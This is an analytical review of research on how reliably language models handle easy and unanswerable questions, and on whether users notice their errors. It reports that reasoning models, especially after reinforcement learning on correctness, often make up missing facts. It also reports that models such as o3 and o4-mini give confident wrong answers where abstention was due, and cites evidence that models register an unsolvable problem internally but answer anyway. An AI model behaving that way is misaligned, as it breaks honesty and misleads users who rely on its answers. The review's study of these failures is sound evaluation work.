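*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) collects more than 35,000 unanswerable questions from 20 datasets. Some rest on a false premise, some have no known answer, and some lack a necessary fact. In the paper's introductory example, a vet prescribes a dog 5 mg of a drug per kilogram, and the owner asks how much to give. Most people would see at once that nobody can answer without the dog's weight. To make more questions that lack a necessary fact, the team deleted everything before the final question in problems from sets such as GSM8K and GPQA.

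They compared two reasoning models with the ordinary models they came from: a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1 with Llama 3.3 70B, and s1.1 with Qwen 2.5 32B. The reasoning versions abstained 24% less often on average when they should have. They did worse even on maths and science, where reasoning had made them more accurate on questions that do have answers. Often they simply made up the missing information. Allowing s1.1 more tokens raised its accuracy further, while its abstention stayed flat on one set and got worse on another. (Results for OpenAI's o1 were mixed.)

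This is a nearly pure case of substitution. The model gives more right answers, but also more wrong ones where it should have declined to answer. The responses it lost were real abstentions rather than a base model's rambling.

Both of those reasoning models learned from examples of written reasoning, however, so the comparison doesn't test the reward for correctness directly. A second experiment tested it more directly using Tülu 3, an open family of models built on Llama 3.1, whose developers released versions from each stage of training. Instruction tuning and preference training both tended to improve abstention on most kinds of question, with missing context as the main exception. The final stage, reinforcement learning on checkable answers, made abstention worse. This fits the incentive to guess, and also suggests that preference training isn't always the cause of the problem. The experiment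 covered only one family of models, and it relied on a smaller language model to judge which responses counted as abstentions, which agreed with human labels 88% of the time.

The models often seemed to detect that something was wrong, since their reasoning contained more expressions of doubt than their final answers did. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that reasoning models internally register that a problem is unsolvable but don't say so. If that is right, the models lack only the tendency to give "there isn't enough information" as a final answer, and rewarding that answer might restore it.

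### More claims from o3

OpenAI's system card for o3 and o4-mini shows a similar pattern on questions that do have answers. PersonQA tests publicly available facts about people, and SimpleQA is the set of short factual questions. The card gives accuracy and a "hallucination rate" without stating the denominator. If both are shares of all questions, the remainder, shown in the last column, must be questions the model didn't answer.

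| | Correct | Wrong | No answer (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PersonQA, o1 | 47% | 16% | 37% |
| PersonQA, o3 | 59% | 33% | 8% |
| PersonQA, o4-mini | 36% | 48% | 16% |
| SimpleQA, o1 | 47% | 44% | 9% |
| SimpleQA, o3 | 49% | 51% | 0% |
| SimpleQA, o4-mini | 20% | 79% | 1% |

On PersonQA, o3 gave wrong answers twice as often as the older o1, but it also gave more right ones. OpenAI says this is because o3 makes more claims overall, both accurate and inaccurate, which is consistent with the calculated column. Compared with o1, o3's rate of right answers rose by 12 percentage points and its rate of wrong answers by 17. If a right answer earns one point, o3 scores higher than o1 only when the penalty for a wrong answer is less than 12/17, or about 0.7 points. Unlike o3, o4-mini was also less accurate than o1. OpenAI attributes this to its size, because smaller models know less about the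 world.

All three are reasoning models, so these figures can't show that reasoning causes false claims. PersonQA is also internal to OpenAI. Willison (2025) wrote on his blog that he could find no further details about it, and he doubted that the result deserved dozens of headlines about o3 hallucinating more. It's hard to say how many of PersonQA's questions are easy.

Nor did every later reasoning model follow o3: GPT-5-mini, which OpenAI released a few months afterwards, is the model that often abstained on SimpleQA.

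## How reliable are current models on simple tasks?

When a model scores 95% on a set of easy questions, the remaining 5% may not all be the model's mistakes. Some questions have the wrong official answer, and others have no answer. At about this score, researchers usually call the benchmark saturated, attribute the remaining errors to faulty questions and move on to a harder benchmark. This makes sense for tracking progress on difficult problems, but if models still fail easy questions, those failures are among the remaining errors.

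### Mistakes in the answer key

Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, re-examined fifteen saturated benchmarks to separate real model failures from faulty questions. Most of the benchmarks test tasks that are easy for people, such as one-step arithmetic, school word problems, counting objects, reading a short passage and working out what a pronoun refers to. The hardest tests high-school maths. They gave several leading models 109 to 600 questions from each benchmark and inspected every question that at least one model got wrong. They corrected wrong official answers and removed questions that contradicted themselves, lacked necessary information or had several defensible answers.

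In one GSM8K problem, cows are in ten stalls, and then more are added to each of "the twenty stalls". SQuAD2.0, a reading test with some deliberately unanswerable questions, includes the question "What isn't the gender income inequality in Bahrain?", which a worker created by changing "is" to "isn't". The team removed 26 of 300 GSM8K questions and 86 of 250 SQuAD2.0 questions.

On SVAMP, another set of school word problems, models averaged 18.8 errors on the 300 original questions (6.3%) and 4.3 on the 273 that remained after faulty questions were removed (about 1.6%). On eight of the fourteen text benchmarks, faulty questions caused more than half of the apparent errors.

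On the Winograd pronoun questions, though, they caused only a tenth. In one question, someone stirs coffee with a pen and regrets it because "it got full of ink". Most of the models, including o3-mini and DeepSeek-V3, answered that "it" was the pen rather than the coffee.

The table gives error counts for seven of the 24 models. The last column adds up the errors on all fourteen text sets.

| Errors on the cleaned sets | GSM8K (274) | High-school maths (268) | SQuAD2.0 (164) | Winograd (195) | All text sets (2,752) |
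|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1, high effort | 2 | 1 | 5 | 5 | 13 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1 | 2 | 6 | 7 | 29 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024) | 3 | 21 | 3 | 3 | 39 |
| o3-mini, high effort | 1 | 2 | 35 | 14 | 62 |
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | 4 | 22 | 9 | 10 | 65 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 24 | 16 | 27 | 135 |
| Mistral Small | 19 | 62 | 21 | 39 | 275 |

Vendrow and colleagues write that on most of the tasks, no model was perfect, but their own counts show only five of the fifteen sets on which every model made an error: the four in the table and a set of questions about photographs. On the other ten, o1 made no errors.

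The error counts don't follow human difficulty very well. Most people would find the pronoun questions easier than high-school maths, but o1 missed five pronoun questions and one maths question. Claude 3.5 Sonnet missed three pronoun questions and 21 maths questions.

Some failures depended on details that don't seem difficult. The June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet correctly calculated that a school trip needed exactly 737 buses, then rounded up to 738 on the grounds that there can't be a fraction of a bus. It made this mistake on 20% of similar problems whose answer was a prime number. When asked which of two events happened second, three other models named the first in over 85% of cases, though some models had no trouble with such questions.

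These results give no evidence that larger models do worse. The 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 made 108 errors on the text sets, and the 405-billion-parameter version made 58. But all of these models date from January 2025 or earlier, so the counts are a poor guide to the error rates of models in late 2026.

The cleaning could also miss errors in the answer key. If every model gave the same wrong answer as the key, nobody inspected the question, so it stayed in the set and counted as a success for all of them.

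Faulty questions can make a new model look less reliable than an old one when it is more reliable. Suppose an answer key is wrong on 5 of 100 questions, and the old model gives the same five wrong answers. If it gets 93 of the other 95 right, it scores 98%. A new model that answers all 100 questions correctly scores 95%.

### What a perfect score can show

A perfect answer key still leaves the problem of chance. If a model fails a fraction $p$ of all questions of some kind, the probability that it gets through $n$ of them without an error is

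$$(1-p)^n$$

The largest $p$ that remains plausible after a perfect score is the one that makes this probability 5%. For 200 questions, that $p$ is about 1.5%, so a model with a perfect score could still fail about one question in 67. In general, after $n$ questions without an error, the upper limit on the error rate, with 95% confidence, is about $3/n$.

Engineers often express reliability as a number of nines, and five nines means success 99.999% of the time. Demonstrating five nines takes about 300,000 questions, all answered correctly. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* that estimating a failure rate of one in 100,000, with a standard error of a tenth of that rate, takes about 10 million responses.

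They also point out that GPT-5.2 Thinking and Gemini 3 Pro got perfect scores on the 2025 AIME, a mathematics competition with 30 problems. These scores are strong evidence of ability but weak evidence of reliability, because by the same calculation a single perfect run is consistent with an error rate of up to 9.5% on problems like these.

Comparing two models also takes many questions. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the error rate from 1% to 2%, at the usual 5% significance level, a researcher needs about 2,300 questions per model. Detecting a rise from 0.1% to 0.2% takes about 23,500. With a few hundred questions, a researcher could miss a doubling or halving of the error rate on easy questions.

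Asking the same 200 questions a hundred times produces 20,000 responses, which give a precise failure rate for those questions but very little information about the questions the test left out. This matters a lot if a model fails a few particular questions nearly every time and the others almost never.

### Looking where the failures are

Kim and colleagues found that failures cluster in this way, and used the clusters to measure rare errors with less computation. As in *GSM-Symbolic*, they used GSM8K templates to generate versions of problems with different names and numbers, about 100,000 for each of nine problems. They tested three fairly small models: Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, gpt-oss-20b at low reasoning effort, and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite.

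In one template, someone juggles a number of balls, a fraction of them are golf balls, and a fraction of those are blue. The second fraction can take 31 values, but 82% of gpt-oss-20b's failures came from one of them, 2/7. Given 84 golf balls, of which 2/7 were blue, it repeatedly answered 12 instead of 24. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite had similar trouble with 35 × 43. Qwen2.5-Math struggled with a recipe that gave sugar and water as a ratio of teaspoons to cups, because it tried to convert the cups to teaspoons unnecessarily.

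The method, called the cross-entropy method, starts by choosing every name and number at random. After each round, it raises the probability of the values that appeared in failures, so the next round contains more of them. After ten rounds, the sample is full of questions that the model tends to get wrong. The failure rate in that sample is far too high, so each failure counts only in proportion to how often its question would come up under ordinary random sampling:

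$$\text{weight} = \frac{\text{probability under random sampling}}{\text{probability under the learned sampling}}$$

Suppose, for example, that a model fails only when the fraction is 2/7, and then 1% of the time. Since 2/7 comes up once in 31 questions, the true failure rate is about 0.032%, and 10,000 random questions would produce only about three failures. If the learned sampling uses 2/7 half the time, 10,000 questions would produce about 50. Each failure then has a weight of (1/31)/(1/2), or about 0.065, and 50 × 0.065 / 10,000 is again about 0.032%. Both methods give the same estimate, but an estimate based on 50 failures varies much less between runs than one based on three.

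The table shows each model's results at the largest number of answers per question that the team used with it. The last column shows the biggest reduction in the number of questions needed for an equally precise estimate.

| Model | Answers per question | Lowest failure rate above zero | Highest failure rate | Templates with no failures | Biggest saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 16 | 0.020% | 7.2% | 1 of 9 | 17 times |
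| gpt-oss-20b, low effort | 24 | 0.017% | 1.9% | 4 of 9 | 7 times |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 16 | 0.033% | 2.6% | 5 of 9 | 156 times |

The 156-fold reduction is exceptional. On most templates the method needed between a tenth and half as many questions, and on a few it needed almost as many because the failures were too spread out. Each question also counts as one inference, even if the model answered it 16 times.

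The researchers scored the majority vote over several answers, which removes most random slips and leaves the errors a model makes consistently. A user who asks once would therefore see more failures than the table shows. On the sugar-and-water template, Qwen2.5-Math's failure rate was 0.3% with four votes and 0.02% with sixteen.

The highest failure rates in the table come from more complex templates, such as one about dice-roll probabilities. On an easier template about fish, with 16 votes each, the three models failed 0.025%, 0.033% and 0.061% of the time. All three would most likely get a perfect score on a 200-question test drawn from that template, although one fails more than twice as often as another.

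For the templates with no failures, Kim and colleagues report an upper limit of 0.00053% on the failure rate, which would meet the five-nines standard. But that limit assumes a million independent trials, and the team had reused stored answers to about 100,000 questions. If each question counts as one trial, the limit is ten times higher and no longer meets the standard. The method can't help here either, because it learns from failures and samples at random until it finds one.

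### One instruction in ten versions

While a template changes the numbers in a question, Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025) also varied the wording in *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following*. They started from IFEval, a set of 541 prompts with simple requirements that a program can check, such as writing a blog post about sleep with at least 400 words. They used a language model to write nine variants of each prompt. Three changed only the wording, three added a harmless extra requirement, and three slightly altered the requirement or the task, for example to "around 450 words". A model passes a group of ten prompts only if it satisfies the original and all nine variants.

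GPT-5, the most reliable of the 46 models, satisfied 95.9% of the original prompts but passed only 78.4% of the groups. Llama 3.3 70B, the best open model, fell from 92.1% to 71.0%, and a 2023 version of GPT-3.5-turbo fell from 61.6% to 27.9%.

These drops look worse than they are. A score that requires ten successes out of ten has to be lower than a score that requires one out of one, unless a model always fails the same prompts. If a model had a 95.9% chance of satisfying each prompt, independently of the others, it would satisfy all ten only 65.8% of the time. GPT-5 did better than that, so its failures tend to fall in the same groups. The size of the drop doesn't show how much the changes in wording contributed, and the average pass rate on the variants would be a better measure of their effect.

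Variants that added a requirement were harder for GPT-5 than rewordings. The model satisfied the original and all three rewordings in 90.4% of groups, but the original and all three variants with an added requirement in only 86.5%.

Faulty variants could also lower the scores. If 1% of variants were impossible to satisfy, about 9% of the groups would be impossible to pass. Dong and colleagues guarded against this with an automatic checker, which caught 2,997 of 3,000 deliberately flawed prompts. GPT-5's score is also evidence that at least 78.4% of the groups are sound.

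Newer models from the same developer generally did better. The 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 passed 57.1% of groups, while the same-sized version of Llama 3.3 passed 71.0%. Larger models usually did better too, though Qwen3-14B passed more groups than Qwen3-32B. Even with these improvements, a near-perfect score on the original prompts overstated how consistently the models follow simple instructions. The results don't show how people would do on the same test, and few people would write ten blog posts of the right length without ever miscounting.

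### Trick questions

*BrainBench* (Tang, 2026) has 100 questions in 20 categories that are closer to what most people mean by easy. In one, you have to return a rental car to an agency across the street and must choose whether to walk or drive. In another, your internet connection is down and you must choose between searching online for a solution and calling the provider. Each question has a tempting wrong answer that would be right in many similar situations. Tang tested eight models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

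| Model | Accuracy | Questions right in every run |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 39.7% | 24% |
| GPT-4o | 39.7% | 27% |
| GPT-5.4 | 70.7% | 63% |
| GPT-5.4, thinking | 74.0% | 64% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 74.3% | 58% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 76.7% | 69% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 77.3% | 71% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, thinking | 80.3% | 74% |

With 100 questions, the gaps among the last six models are small enough to be due to chance. The 31-point gap between GPT-4o and GPT-5.4 is too large for that, but it probably overstates the general improvement. Tang built the categories partly from reported failures of existing models, which puts those models at a disadvantage, and newer models may have seen similar puzzles in training.

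The best model still got about a fifth of its responses wrong, but it is hard to say how bad that is because no people took the test. All eight models got the same three questions wrong every time. Tang calls these shared blind spots, and they may be, but Vendrow and colleagues would have checked questions like these for a mistake in the answer key.

Differences within a single category are weak evidence of decline, because each category has only five questions. On questions with nested negations and exceptions, GPT-4o mini scored 73% and GPT-5.4 with thinking scored 47%. The paper describes ten runs per question, but its total of 300 responses per model implies three. With three runs, the scores would correspond to 11 and 7 correct responses out of 15, and a single ambiguous question could account for most of the difference. The same applies to the categories in which thinking appeared to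 hurt, such as everyday physics, where GPT-5.4 lost 27 points, or four responses out of 15, with thinking switched on.

### Tangled ropes and separate fields

The largest gap between people and models is on questions about images. *An Exam for Active Observers* (Zhang, Tao and colleagues, 2026) introduced ActiveVision, a set of 85 pictures across 17 tasks, with questions that require looking back and forth. One task is to follow a rope through a tangle and list the labels along it, and another is to count the separate regions in an aerial view. Three people, working alone, averaged 96.1% and took about half a minute per picture. The best of six models, GPT-5.5 at its highest reasoning effort, scored 10.6% and got nothing right on 11 of the 17 tasks. Claude Fable 5 scored 3.5%.

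Raising GPT-5.5's reasoning from none to the highest setting improved its score only from 2.4% to 10.6%, while its cost per picture rose nearly a hundredfold. The models undercounted by more as the number of items increased. When they had to follow a path, they usually went wrong within the first step or two.

Letting models write and run image-processing programs helped much more. An agent based on Claude Fable 5 reached 50.6%, and one based on GPT-5.5 37.6%. Sometimes a program misread a shadow or a texture, and the model accepted the result even though the mistake was easy to see in the marked-up picture.

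People's score of 96% is good evidence that the questions are sound and that people can answer them with a little patience. But the researchers designed the tasks so that a short description of the picture would not be enough to answer the questions, which is where they expected models to be weak. An image generator also made the final pictures, so they may differ from photographs in ways that affect models more than people. With only five pictures per task, the differences between models mean very little. The two versions of Claude Opus got four and two pictures right, and Claude Fable 5 got three.

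ActiveVision is evidence that a model near the top of reasoning and coding rankings can fail almost completely at a task that people find easy. It gives no reason to think that the models tested are this bad at easy text questions.

### A level or a trend?

Most of these tests measure how often models fail at one point in time, so they can't show whether the models are getting worse. The table separates these results from evidence of change over time.

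| Test | Level of failure | Change between models |
|---|---|---|
| Cleaned benchmarks | 0.5% of text questions for the best model | Fewer errors in larger models of a family |
| GSM8K templates | From none found to 7.2%, after voting | None measured |
| Instruction variants | 21.6% of groups for the best model | Fewer failures in newer models |
| BrainBench | About 20% for the best model | Large improvement from GPT-4o to GPT-5.4 |
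| ActiveVision | 89.4% for the best model | None that stands out from chance |

The three tests that allow some comparison between models all show improvement, and none shows accuracy on easy questions falling. They provide little evidence about lag, because they don't compare easy and hard questions, or about substitution, because they count a non-answer as a failure. None of the five tests covers a model released after July 2026.

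### Is there a safe operating region?

In the 2024 Nature study, Zhou and colleagues looked for a level of difficulty below which models made no errors, and found none. Results on the cleaned benchmarks are more encouraging, as o1 answered all 1,851 questions in ten of the sets correctly, which would put its error rate below about 0.16%. That estimate is a little optimistic because it leaves out the five sets on which o1 made mistakes. Models also seem very reliable on some of the GSM8K templates.

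These models are reliable on particular sets of easy questions, though, more than on easy questions in general. A user would need to know that a question resembles the ones in a particular set, and can't tell that from its apparent difficulty alone. o1 was less reliable on pronouns than on high-school maths, and gpt-oss-20b generally did well on the juggling problem with other fractions but not with 2/7.

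One way to look for larger regions is to measure difficulty on several scales instead of one. *General scales unlock AI evaluation* (*Nature*, 2026) rates tasks separately on different demands, such as how much knowledge or reasoning they require. For each model and each demand, it plots the success rate against the level of the demand. A question about tracing a rope and a question about a national capital might both count as easy on a single scale. But the rope question demands a lot of visual attention and almost no knowledge, so rating those demands separately makes a model's failure on it less surprising.

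A safe operating region would appear as a stretch of low demand where the curve stays at 100%. A question that makes a low demand of one kind may make a high demand of another, so the low end of a curve is informative only if the other demands are also low. An ordinary logistic curve also has to approach 100% as demand falls, so it would hide the failures of a model that gets 2% of the simplest questions wrong because of awkward tokens or a tempting phrase, as may have happened with the Alice in Wonderland problem. The raw success rates at the lowest demand levels are therefore safer evidence than the fitted curve.

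A set of questions that a model rarely gets wrong is useful only if people can tell from a question alone that it belongs to the set. Current evidence suggests that newer models rarely make errors on many kinds of simple question, but nobody has shown a general level of human difficulty below which they are reliable.

### What a test for decline would need

Nobody designed these tests to find out whether newer models do worse on easy questions, and none could reliably detect a small decline. A test that could would need to meet these conditions:

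1. Compare models that differ in only one respect. Good candidates are several sizes trained on the same text, or one model saved before and after each stage of training. GPT-4o and GPT-5.4 differ in too many ways to show what caused a change.
2. Check the answers without relying on models alone. Researchers should inspect every question on which any model disagrees with the key, and a random sample of the rest to catch mistakes that all the models share. Having people answer the questions would also reveal which ones are ambiguous.
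3. Sort the questions by human difficulty before testing any model, and don't pick them because some model failed them. The easiest group has to be large, with at least 2,300 questions to detect a rise in errors from 1% to 2%.
4. Record correct, avoidant and incorrect responses separately, and mark which of the avoidant ones are real abstentions. Then compare the models question by question.
5. Ask each question several times and in several wordings, and report single answers as well as majority votes. Repetition separates occasional slips from consistent failures, but the budget should go first to more questions, because a model's consistent failures may lie in the ones that nobody asked.

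## Do people notice when a model gets an easy question wrong?

A wrong answer to an easy question does little harm if the user catches it, but users only catch mistakes when they check. In a made-up example, an old model gets 20 of 100 easy questions wrong. Its user checks every answer, catches 16 of the mistakes and misses 4. A new model gets only 5 wrong, but its user has seen it solve competition problems and has stopped checking its answers to easy questions, so the user accepts all 5. That is one more uncaught mistake than with the old model, even though the new model makes a quarter as many mistakes.

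Not checking can be sensible. If a check takes ten seconds and catches any mistake, and an undetected mistake wastes five minutes, checking saves time only when the model is wrong more than once in 30 answers. The new model is wrong once in 20, so its user should still be checking. The user wrongly judged the model's error rate on simple questions by its success on hard ones.

Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* (2026) warns that people might stop fact-checking altogether if AI is right often enough. Most of the research tests this prediction indirectly, by measuring how well people spot errors when asked to, or what they expect of a model after seeing a few of its answers.

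### When people are asked to check

Zhou and colleagues ran two surveys for their Nature study, with participants from Prolific, a website that recruits people for paid research. In the first, participants judged how hard questions were and tried to answer them, so the researchers could compare how hard a question seems with how well people do on it. This survey also supplied the study's difficulty scale. In the second, participants marked each model output as correct, avoidant or incorrect, or said that they were unsure. A wrong answer is dangerous when a participant marks it as correct.

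Easy questions would be safe if models rarely got them wrong and people caught the few errors that remained. Zhou and colleagues found this only for easy additions and for a wider range of anagrams, which they attribute to how simple those answers are to verify. Anyone can check an anagram by comparing the letters, but checking which city is the largest within 98 km of Altea, in Spain, requires a map and the population of every candidate.

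Anagrams were also among the tasks on which the GPT models most clearly failed easy items, so the safe region there probably comes more from people catching errors than from the models' accuracy. Answers to easy questions aren't always easy to check. Listing the drugs in a patient's medical history takes little skill, but checking someone else's list means reading the whole history.

Volunteers typically mistook 10% to 40% of wrong answers for right ones, according to Engadget's *Advanced AI chatbots are less likely to admit they don’t have all*. The article quotes co-author José Hernández-Orallo's conclusion that "Humans are not able to supervise these models." That conclusion is too strong if the percentages are shares of the wrong answers, as Engadget's wording suggests. If a model got 20 of 100 questions wrong, people would then accept 2 to 8 of the 20 wrong answers.

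Participants could tell which questions were hard, but they did not reject more of the answers to those questions. The researchers call this over-reliance. It doesn't show that people were especially careless with easy questions.

The survey probably overstates how many errors people catch in daily life, because participants were asked to judge each answer, and a user who trusts the model may not check. It could also understate how many errors a motivated user can catch, because the participants were mostly non-experts earning £9 an hour who had no use for the answers. Someone who needs the right answer and has a calculator or a search engine might do better. The study also tested older models. Newer ones make fewer errors on simple tasks, though training on human feedback can make the remaining errors more convincing.

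### From one answer to the next

People have to decide what to ask a model before they can check its answer, and they can't test it on everything first. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, measured how people generalize from one answer to another. Respondents estimated how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, saw how a model had answered a different question, and could then revise their estimate. The survey didn't name any model, so opinions of a particular company or product couldn't affect the result.

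The questions came from 57 MMLU subjects and 22 tasks in BIG-Bench Hard, a benchmark of problems chosen to be difficult for language models. In a pilot with random pairs of questions, most people didn't change their estimates, which is reasonable, since a correct answer about a television sitcom is little evidence that a model can add. To avoid collecting thousands of unchanged estimates, the researchers ran the survey in seven stages. After each stage, they trained BERT, a small language model from 2018, to predict which pairs would change people's estimates, and used more of those pairs in the next stage. They collected 18,972 examples in total. Each respondent received $2.50 for judging 15 pairs.

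People's reactions were fairly predictable. In a final test on 492 pairs, the researchers scored each method by the chance that it gives a higher prediction to a pair that changed people's beliefs than to a pair that didn't, so guessing scores 0.5. BERT scored 0.81, compared with 0.64 for GPT-4 given ten examples and 0.60 for a simple rule based only on whether the first answer was right.

The researchers then used BERT to estimate people's reactions to 10,000 random pairs of questions. On average, a wrong answer to one question had a 46% chance of changing someone's belief about the other, compared with 32% for a right answer. In one pair, a correct answer to a basic question about color barely changed the belief that the model could solve a complex chemistry problem, but a wrong answer changed it much more. People apparently assume that anyone who fails an easy question will fail a hard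 one too, which is usually true of humans.

The same reasoning in the other direction leads users to trust a model on easy questions. Llama-2 70B correctly answered an economics question about how much of their extra income people spend. Respondents who saw this became more confident that the model could also work out

$$(-8 \times 1 \times -1 + -5) + (-2 - -3 + 1 \times -7)$$

which is −3, and the model got it wrong. It also knew what Hume thought morality was based on, but failed a question about whether stabbing someone, or taking away a child's games as a punishment, was clearly wrong. These are chosen examples, so they illustrate the problem without showing how common it is.

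Other experiments suggest that the habit is widespread. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) reports that people expect an AI agent's different abilities to be highly correlated, even after seeing evidence to the contrary. In *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025), participants predicted what GPT-4o would choose on a person's behalf in a set of decision problems. Their predictions were much closer to what people chose than to what GPT-4o chose. The experiment didn't test right and wrong answers, but someone who expects a model to choose as a person would may well expect the same questions to be easy for it.

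### How a better model can serve its user worse

Vafa and colleagues use an example from mathematics to show why such expectations matter. One model can do only arithmetic, while another can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus, which students learn first. The second model can do everything the first can, so it can't score lower on any fixed test.

Suppose a user has 100 questions of each kind. The user correctly concludes that the first model is good only for arithmetic. But after seeing the second model solve a multivariable problem, the user trusts it with every question. The user gets one point for each right answer and none for a question they don't give the model.

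| Invented figures | Arithmetic model | Arithmetic and multivariable model |
|---|---|---|
| Questions the user asks | 100 | 300 |
| Right answers | 100 | 200 |
| Wrong answers | 0 | 100 |
| Score if a wrong answer costs half a point | 100 | 150 |
| Score if a wrong answer costs 9 points | 100 | −700 |

The more capable model does better when mistakes carry a small penalty and far worse when they carry a large one. The rule for when a model should abstain also applies to its user. If a wrong answer loses 9 points, the user should ask only when at least 90% sure the model will answer correctly. The user here follows this rule but is wrong about the model. Vafa and colleagues prove that, for any two such models, some pattern of use makes the weaker one perform better, provided that neither gets everything right or everything wrong. The proof shows that this reversal is possible, but not that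 real users behave this way.

They compared eight real models' answers with the beliefs that BERT predicted people would hold after seeing one answer. If $b$ is the believed chance that a model will answer a question correctly, a correct answer scores $b$ and a wrong one scores $\alpha(1-b)$, where $\alpha$ is the weight given to mistakes. They divided the total by the highest possible total, so perfect expectations would score 1. The table gives the results for four of the models.

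| Confidence the user requires | Alpaca 7B | Llama-2 70B | GPT-3.5-turbo | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.466 | 0.512 | 0.528 | 0.569 |
| 90% | 0.397 | 0.393 | 0.397 | 0.408 |
| 95% | 0.393 | 0.384 | 0.386 | 0.386 |
| 99% | 0.392 | 0.381 | 0.382 | 0.379 |

GPT-4 has the best score of all eight models in the first row and the worst in the last. This is probably because GPT-4 gets the first question right more often, which makes people more confident about the second, including when GPT-4 gets it wrong.

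The reversal is weaker evidence than it looks because the best and worst scores in the last row differ by only 0.013, and chance could account for some of that gap. Each score is based on 500 sampled pairs, and a strong model gets relatively few of them wrong.

The score also doesn't account for how often a model fails. At the 99% threshold, it depends almost entirely on the average chance of failure that people assign to the questions the model gets wrong. Suppose model A gets 60 of 100 questions wrong and people think it has a 40% chance of failing each of those, while model B gets 20 wrong and people think it has a 38% chance of failing each. Model B scores slightly lower. But if people accept answers at a rate equal to their confidence in them, they accept 60 × 0.60 = 36 wrong answers from model A and 20 × 0.62 = 12.4 from model B. The result therefore suggests that people are slightly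 more confident in each of GPT-4's errors, not that they would end up with more errors by using GPT-4.

People also formed these beliefs after seeing a single answer, and Vafa and colleagues expect people's generalizations to change as they learn more about language models. But more experience may not be enough, since the 2023 study found that people's picture of an AI agent remained incomplete, particularly about its strengths and weaknesses. According to the research summary in *Assistant or Actor?* (2026), people revise their expectations of a multi-purpose AI system only cautiously from one task to the next, so their first few interactions disproportionately influence what they later trust it to do.

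*The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026) reports that people overestimate how much efficiency they gain by using AI for simple tasks, such as naming the color you get by mixing white and black. The study's finding isn't about accuracy, but the overestimate would lead people to give a model more of the questions they could have answered themselves.

### After an easy failure

*Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people lose more trust in a model after seeing it fail at something simple than after seeing it fail at something hard. In the study, 577 US adults watched a tool that draws diagrams from written instructions attempt ten diagrams, each with three to seven connected boxes. The tool failed on one, three or five of them, and the failures were either on the simplest diagrams or on the most complex.

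Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool themselves. They would earn 50 cents if it produced the right diagram. A program drew a random price, and anyone who had bid at least that much paid the price and used the tool. Under this rule, people do best by bidding what the chance is worth to them, so the bid measures how much they are willing to rely on the tool.

| Failures seen in ten attempts | Average bid | Implied chance of success (bid ÷ 50 cents) |
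|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27 cents | 54% |
| 3 | 24 cents | 48% |
| 5 | 21 cents | 42% |

People relied on the tool only modestly less after seeing more failures. The tool's success rate in the demonstration fell by 40 percentage points between the first row and the last, while the implied chance fell by only 12 points. The last column is a rough guide because cautious people bid less, and participants had to write their own instructions, so they may have doubted themselves as much as the tool.

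The average bid was 23 cents after failures on easy diagrams and 25 cents after failures on hard ones, which is not a significant difference. This doesn't establish that people treat the two alike. Given the margin of error, a real difference of 3 cents is still plausible, and two additional failures lowered the bid by about that much. The diagrams also covered a far narrower range of difficulty than the one between a three-letter anagram and a graduate-level science question.

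In a questionnaire, however, participants who had seen easy failures lowered their general expectations of AI's usefulness more than those who had seen hard ones, though the difference was small and only just significant. Anthis and colleagues cite two earlier studies, by Papenmeier and colleagues and by Raux and Dreyfuss, that similarly found people judged a system less accurate when it made errors on easy tasks. Easy failures may therefore harm people's opinion of a system without much effect on how often they use it.

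The experiment pointed out every failure to participants, so it measures how people react to errors they know about, not whether they would have noticed them. The errors were also all at one end of the difficulty range, which made the pattern easy to learn. Anthis and colleagues suggest that this is why easy failures did so little damage. People rely on calculators, which are nothing like a person, because they know what a calculator can do. On this account, users could adapt to a model that always failed the same recognizable kind of easy question, but would find it much harder to adapt to one like gpt-oss-20b, whose errors on the juggling problem came mostly from a single fraction.

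## What reduces these errors, and what does it cost?

If a model gives wrong answers where it should abstain, developers can penalize those answers or train the model to decline. If fine-tuning has made the model get some questions wrong that it used to get right, they can try to recover those answers. A model that can count letters or add small numbers but still makes mistakes needs a different remedy, such as a calculator, several attempts or a second check. These last remedies have the best evidence on questions that people find easy, while researchers have tested abstention mostly on hard factual questions.

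### Scores that count wrong answers

The clearest example of what abstention can do comes from a 2025 blog post about hallucination, in which Kalai and colleagues compare two small OpenAI reasoning models on SimpleQA. The newer model is gpt-5-thinking-mini, which they later call GPT-5-mini.

| SimpleQA | o4-mini | gpt-5-thinking-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 24% | 22% |
| Wrong | 75% | 26% |
| Abstained | 1% | 52% |
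| Correct among attempted questions (calculated) | 24% | 46% |

o4-mini's accuracy is two percentage points higher, but it gives almost three times as many wrong answers. If a right answer earns one point, the newer model scores higher when the penalty for a wrong answer is more than 2/49, or about 0.04 points.

The drawback is that the newer model leaves half of the questions unanswered, and more than half of the answers it does give are still wrong. The totals don't show how many of the declined questions it could have answered correctly. The two models differ in more than their willingness to abstain, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of any one training method. OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA* reported in 2024 that the company's first reasoning models declined more questions than GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini did, so reasoning alone doesn't explain o4-mini's guessing.

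Kalai and colleagues want tests to penalize confident errors more than expressions of uncertainty, as some school exams do. They argue that a few new tests of this kind won't be enough while the main leaderboards still rank models by accuracy. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) adds that the scoring matters even more when developers train on a benchmark such as GSM8K, because the model then learns directly from scores that give no credit for abstaining.

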